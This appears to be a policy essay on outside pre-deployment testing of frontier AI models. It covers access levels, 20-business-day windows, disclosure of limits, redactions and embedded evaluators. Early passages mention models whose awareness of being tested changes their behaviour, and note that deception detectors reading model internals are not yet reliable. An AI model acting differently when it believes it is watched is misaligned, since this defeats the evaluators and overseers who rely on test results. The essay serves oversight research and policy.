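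Apollo asks for access to the raw chain of thought, fine-tuning, versions with fewer safeguards, and the model's activations (the internal numbers it computes while producing an answer). It also asks for any "steering" tools that developers use to suppress a model's internal signals that it is being tested. Anthropic used such tools on Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview and saw some forms of misbehaviour increase. More generally, Apollo wants outside evaluators to get whatever access the developer's own evaluators used, unless the developer can show that the outside evaluators don't need it.

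The o3 result shows that awareness can change behaviour, but not that it does so in every model or test. Apollo still tells evaluators who can see only a model's outputs to assume that awareness always affects results. This precaution is reasonable, but it goes further than Apollo's own analysis of GPT-5. Access to a model's internals may not be enough either, because Apollo's preliminary work in 2024 suggested that methods for detecting deception from internals were not reliable enough to use alone.

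Developers also have reasons to hesitate before granting deeper access. Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator with such access could leak ways around a model's safeguards or work out details of its architecture. An evaluator who works for several companies could also unintentionally pass knowledge between them. That risk applies to Apollo, which has tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Protecting against these risks takes staff time, and some companies may lack people with the right experience.

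Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage these problems by letting evaluators run internal analyses through a controlled interface without handing over the model, issuing temporary accounts, logging every action, or requiring work on company premises. A dedicated contact person and standard terms would save staff time. Apollo Research likewise suggests isolated testing environments, but leaves the technical details to future research. Some available tools are still awkward to use. Secure enclaves, for example, let people run computations on data they can't see, but require everyone involved to be online at once.

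## Should every outside evaluation have to state its limits?

Proposals to improve outside testing contain two separate demands. The first is that evaluators publish how much time and access they had, and the second is that developers give them enough of both. A developer that allows three days of testing and lets the evaluator publish that fact meets only the first demand. One that allows two months under a secrecy agreement meets only the second, and outsiders can't check that it did.

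### What the proposals ask for

The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of third-party evaluators, has a voluntary standard called AEF-1, which Transluce's *Governance* page dates to 4 December 2025. Transluce, a nonprofit evaluator, founded and chairs the forum. The standard requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest and answer a checklist about the conditions they worked under. It also requires developers to give evaluators "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated", though Charnock and colleagues point out that it doesn't specify when each kind of access is necessary. The forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), lists METR, Transluce and the biosecurity group SecureBio as early adopters of the standard.

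Under Appendix 3.4 of the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, evaluators should have at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues describe this sometimes as a requirement and sometimes as the period the Code treats as appropriate. If the period is only "appropriate for most" evaluations, a developer that allows ten days could argue that its case is an exception. Signing the Code is voluntary, but signatories use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, so it has more legal weight than the other proposals. The idea of a minimum period is older than the Code. *Required Evaluations*, from the US government agency NTIA, quotes the researcher Toby Shevlane's suggestion that standards or regulation could set "a minimum duration for pre-deployment evaluation".

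STREAM (McCaslin et al., 2025) covers only disclosure, and only for chemical and biological tests. It sets a minimum for what a model report should state about elicitation, including which model version the testers used and how they tried to draw out the ability being tested. Whoever writes the report, usually the developer, is responsible for including this information, but following STREAM is voluntary.

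Charnock and colleagues' three access levels mainly concern provision, but evaluators could also use them as labels in a report.

- **AL1:** the evaluator can query the model, including versions with fewer safeguards, and gets basic information about it over at least 20 business days.
- **AL2:** the evaluator can also fine-tune the model and see its log-probabilities, and learns more about the developer's own tests.
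- **AL3:** the evaluator can also examine the model's internals and read full internal reports, with more than 20 business days to do so.

Charnock and colleagues think AL2 is "clearly within reach" for leading companies. But an evaluator's access can be too uneven for a single label to describe. An evaluator with fine-tuning rights and one week of access would meet part of AL2 but fall short of AL1 on time. Reports would therefore need to state each kind of access separately, as Charnock and colleagues' taxonomy does.

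*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them at the lower levels, but could rule out significant deception by the company at the highest. The paper recommends AAL-1, which it equates with the best current practice, for frontier AI generally, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. Under these recommendations, audit reports would state their scope and level of assurance, and each finding would carry "explicit assumptions and validity conditions" and lapse when these no longer hold. For example, a null result on an early checkpoint could lapse once the developer changed the model substantially.

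The template in *Audit Cards* (2025) is a more direct way to disclose limits. It has fields for the level of access and the computing power, time and money available. An evaluator could fill these in within minutes.

Developers have issued non-binding guidance of their own. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, describes in its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) how member firms arrange "rigorous, secure, and fit-for-purpose" assessments "where appropriate". That wording lets each firm judge when an assessment is worthwhile. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) offers guidance on testing abilities and safeguards and on judging whether the results are valid.

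Governments have moved cautiously. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, published its first best-practice document, NAAIMES (2026), in July. It covers automated evaluations. According to UK AISI, members and other experts discussed reporting but left open what evaluators should share and how flexible a report template should be. Canada's contribution, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, advises evaluators to state what an evaluation is for and what kind of use it represents, because this "helps the audience understand how to interpret and apply the results".

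### Twenty business days in practice

The table compares the EU's figure with six documented access windows. Each window runs from the first day of access to the day before release, or to the end of testing if the evaluator stopped earlier. Window lengths are in weekdays, ignoring public holidays.

| Model | Evaluator | Access window | Weekdays |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | METR | 26 August to 9 September 2024 | 11 |
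| GPT-4.5 | METR | 20 to 26 February 2025 | 5 |
| GPT-5 | METR | 10 July to 6 August 2025 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AISI | 22 to 28 September 2025 | 5 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | METR | 4 to 18 November 2025 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Apollo Research | 24 January to 4 February 2026 | 8 |

Only the GPT-5 evaluation reached 20 business days. The EU published the Code in July 2025, after the first two evaluations. A shorter window does not prove that a company broke the Code, because its 20-business-day figure covers only most evaluations. But the pattern fits Charnock and colleagues' observation in January 2026 that no leading company appeared to have given outside evaluators more than 20 business days.

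Even the GPT-5 evaluation meets the figure only if one counts the time METR had access, since METR worked on it for about three weeks, or roughly 15 weekdays. A rule about access also lets the evaluator start late or assign only one person.

It also matters which version the 20 days apply to. METR, for example, collected most of its GPT-5.1-Codex-Max results in the last week of its access. If the count restarted with every new checkpoint, a developer that updated its model weekly could never release it. But if it never restarted, evaluators could spend most of the period on versions that the public will not use. A dated log of checkpoints avoids this choice, because readers can see how long the evaluator had each one.

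### Would the caveats mean anything?

One objection is that compulsory caveats could become boilerplate. The American and British AI safety institutes' joint report on o1, from December 2024, shows how. The institutes cautioned that they had tested the model in a limited time with finite resources, and that more of either could have broadened their findings. This is true of every evaluation, so it doesn't help a reader judge how likely this one was to miss something.

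METR's log for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is much more useful because its entries are specific to that evaluation. A disclosure rule should therefore require dates, versions, numbers of attempts and hours worked, rather than a general statement of limitations.

Specific questions can still produce uninformative answers. One question on the AEF-1 checklist is whether any evaluation staff "simultaneously work for" the developer or a direct competitor. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that the question doesn't cover recent jobs, past consulting or pending offers. METR answered "No" in its November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, although one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR disclosed the talks, and Bak-Coleman cites that disclosure, but a reader who looked only at the answer to that question would not have learned of them. Medical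 journals solved part of this problem long ago by asking about a fixed period before publication. *PNAS*, a general science journal, asks about the previous 48 months.

Researchers could test whether stating limits in detail changes what readers conclude. They could show two groups the same finding that a model did not demonstrate an ability, one with a general disclaimer and the other with a dated log, and ask how likely the model is to have that ability. If both groups gave the same answers, the remaining argument for requiring logs would be their value to specialists.

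A second worry is that a heavily qualified report still lends the developer credibility. Zach Stein-Perlman's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025) concerns the companies' own reports, but its argument also applies to outside evaluations. Stein-Perlman mainly objects that companies publish results, often strong ones, without explaining why these show that a model is safe. They also draw out too little of their models' ability and share too little for outsiders to judge how much this matters. Disclosing limits would give outsiders more of the information they need, but it wouldn't explain why the results show safety. A system card can state an evaluator's access window accurately and still not explain why a model that fails the evaluator's tasks is safe.

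Bak-Coleman goes further, writing that AEF-1's guidelines "paint independence over" evaluations that industry has captured. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) makes a related complaint that safety claims rest entirely on tests by the companies themselves or by assessors they chose.

An evaluator could withhold its conclusion, as Apollo did for Claude Opus 4.6. But if every careful evaluator did this, developers would have only their own tests and those of less careful evaluators. A better remedy is to require developers to repeat the main limits wherever they cite the result, including in a system card's summary. Evaluators can also publish disagreements that a company cannot easily use as an endorsement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic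 risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### Secrets, goodwill and release dates

Disclosure can conflict with both the developer's and the evaluator's confidentiality. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that evaluators need privacy too, because it is hard to fully trust an evaluation without it. UK AISI also reports a concern from the network's discussions that disclosing detailed methods might help others reproduce a dangerous ability.

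These are good reasons to keep some prompts, tasks and transcripts private, but much weaker reasons to withhold the dates of access or the number of attempts, which reveal little about how a model works or how to misuse it. For more sensitive material, Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a redacted report and giving the full version to the company's board and, in some cases, regulators. This protects secrets, but the public has to trust people it can't question. It helps if the published version at least identifies what kind of evidence is missing.

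Evaluators' dependence on developers is harder to fix. An evaluator that embarrasses a company may not get access to its next model, and Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 cannot prevent the prospect of future access from influencing current evaluations. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a common fund that leading companies would pay into, with the Frontier Model Forum providing the first money. This would make evaluators less financially dependent on any single company, but METR already takes no payment for its evaluations and still needs the companies' permission to run them.

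The signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum's letter therefore ask for reliable funding and protection against retaliation. A uniform disclosure rule would also help a little, because if every evaluator had to publish its access window, a company would have less reason to resent any one of them for doing so.

Longer tests may also delay releases, a drawback that Charnock and colleagues accept. This is a reason against giving evaluators more time, but not against stating how much time they had, since publishing the dates of a short test delays nothing. Starting earlier can reduce the delay, but the evaluator then tests a less finished model. A company could also release on schedule and let the evaluator continue afterwards, as long as nobody describes the unfinished work as a completed pre-deployment evaluation.

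### Evaluators inside the companies

In 2026 several developers began letting evaluators examine how they build and use models internally. This access eased some of the old limits but made the right to publish more important.

METR's pilot Frontier Risk Report, published in May, included an AEF-1 checklist, but participating companies could withdraw from the report without METR telling the public. If a company with worrying results left unnoticed, the remaining companies would look safer than the whole group, and no description of the published evaluations could correct that impression. Even a count of withdrawals would let readers allow for the missing companies.

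Anthropic announced in October that it had given six METR staff employee-like access. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to METR's reports but cannot veto them. METR's first results, published on 5 November, concerned the speed of Anthropic's AI research, not the safety of a single model. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), between 12 August and 29 October METR held around fifteen interviews and put in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. That comes to roughly 28 person-weeks, a figure readers can't calculate for most pre-deployment evaluations.

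The main limit on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was redaction rather than time. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up its competitors. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it had the right to reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

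Disclosing redactions is better than making them without saying so, because readers know which conclusions they have to take on trust. They still can't check those conclusions, and METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Some redactions were difficult even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names its assessors as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The pilots differ in scale. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, or about 24 person-months. Transluce's *Announcing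 an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site, reviewing how well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception.

Apollo considers it essential that its agreement with OpenAI allows it to publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work. Apollo calls this "meta-transparency". Because the contract gives it this right, Apollo does not have to rely on OpenAI's goodwill each time it wants to mention a limit.

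The access that developers provide is more disputed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but also judges that the pilot falls short of the promise. Apollo describes its access as "scoped". The signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum's letter had asked for the same access as senior staff doing comparable work, and for time limits on redactions.

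For embedded evaluators, other limits are therefore now more informative than the number of days. Apollo could spend all four months at OpenAI and still miss a problem in a system outside its agreed scope. Readers also need to know which systems the evaluators asked to see and could not, what the company removed from the report, and how long it delayed publication. A delay matters most when the finding concerns a model the company is about to release, because a warning that arrives after release cannot affect the decision to release it.
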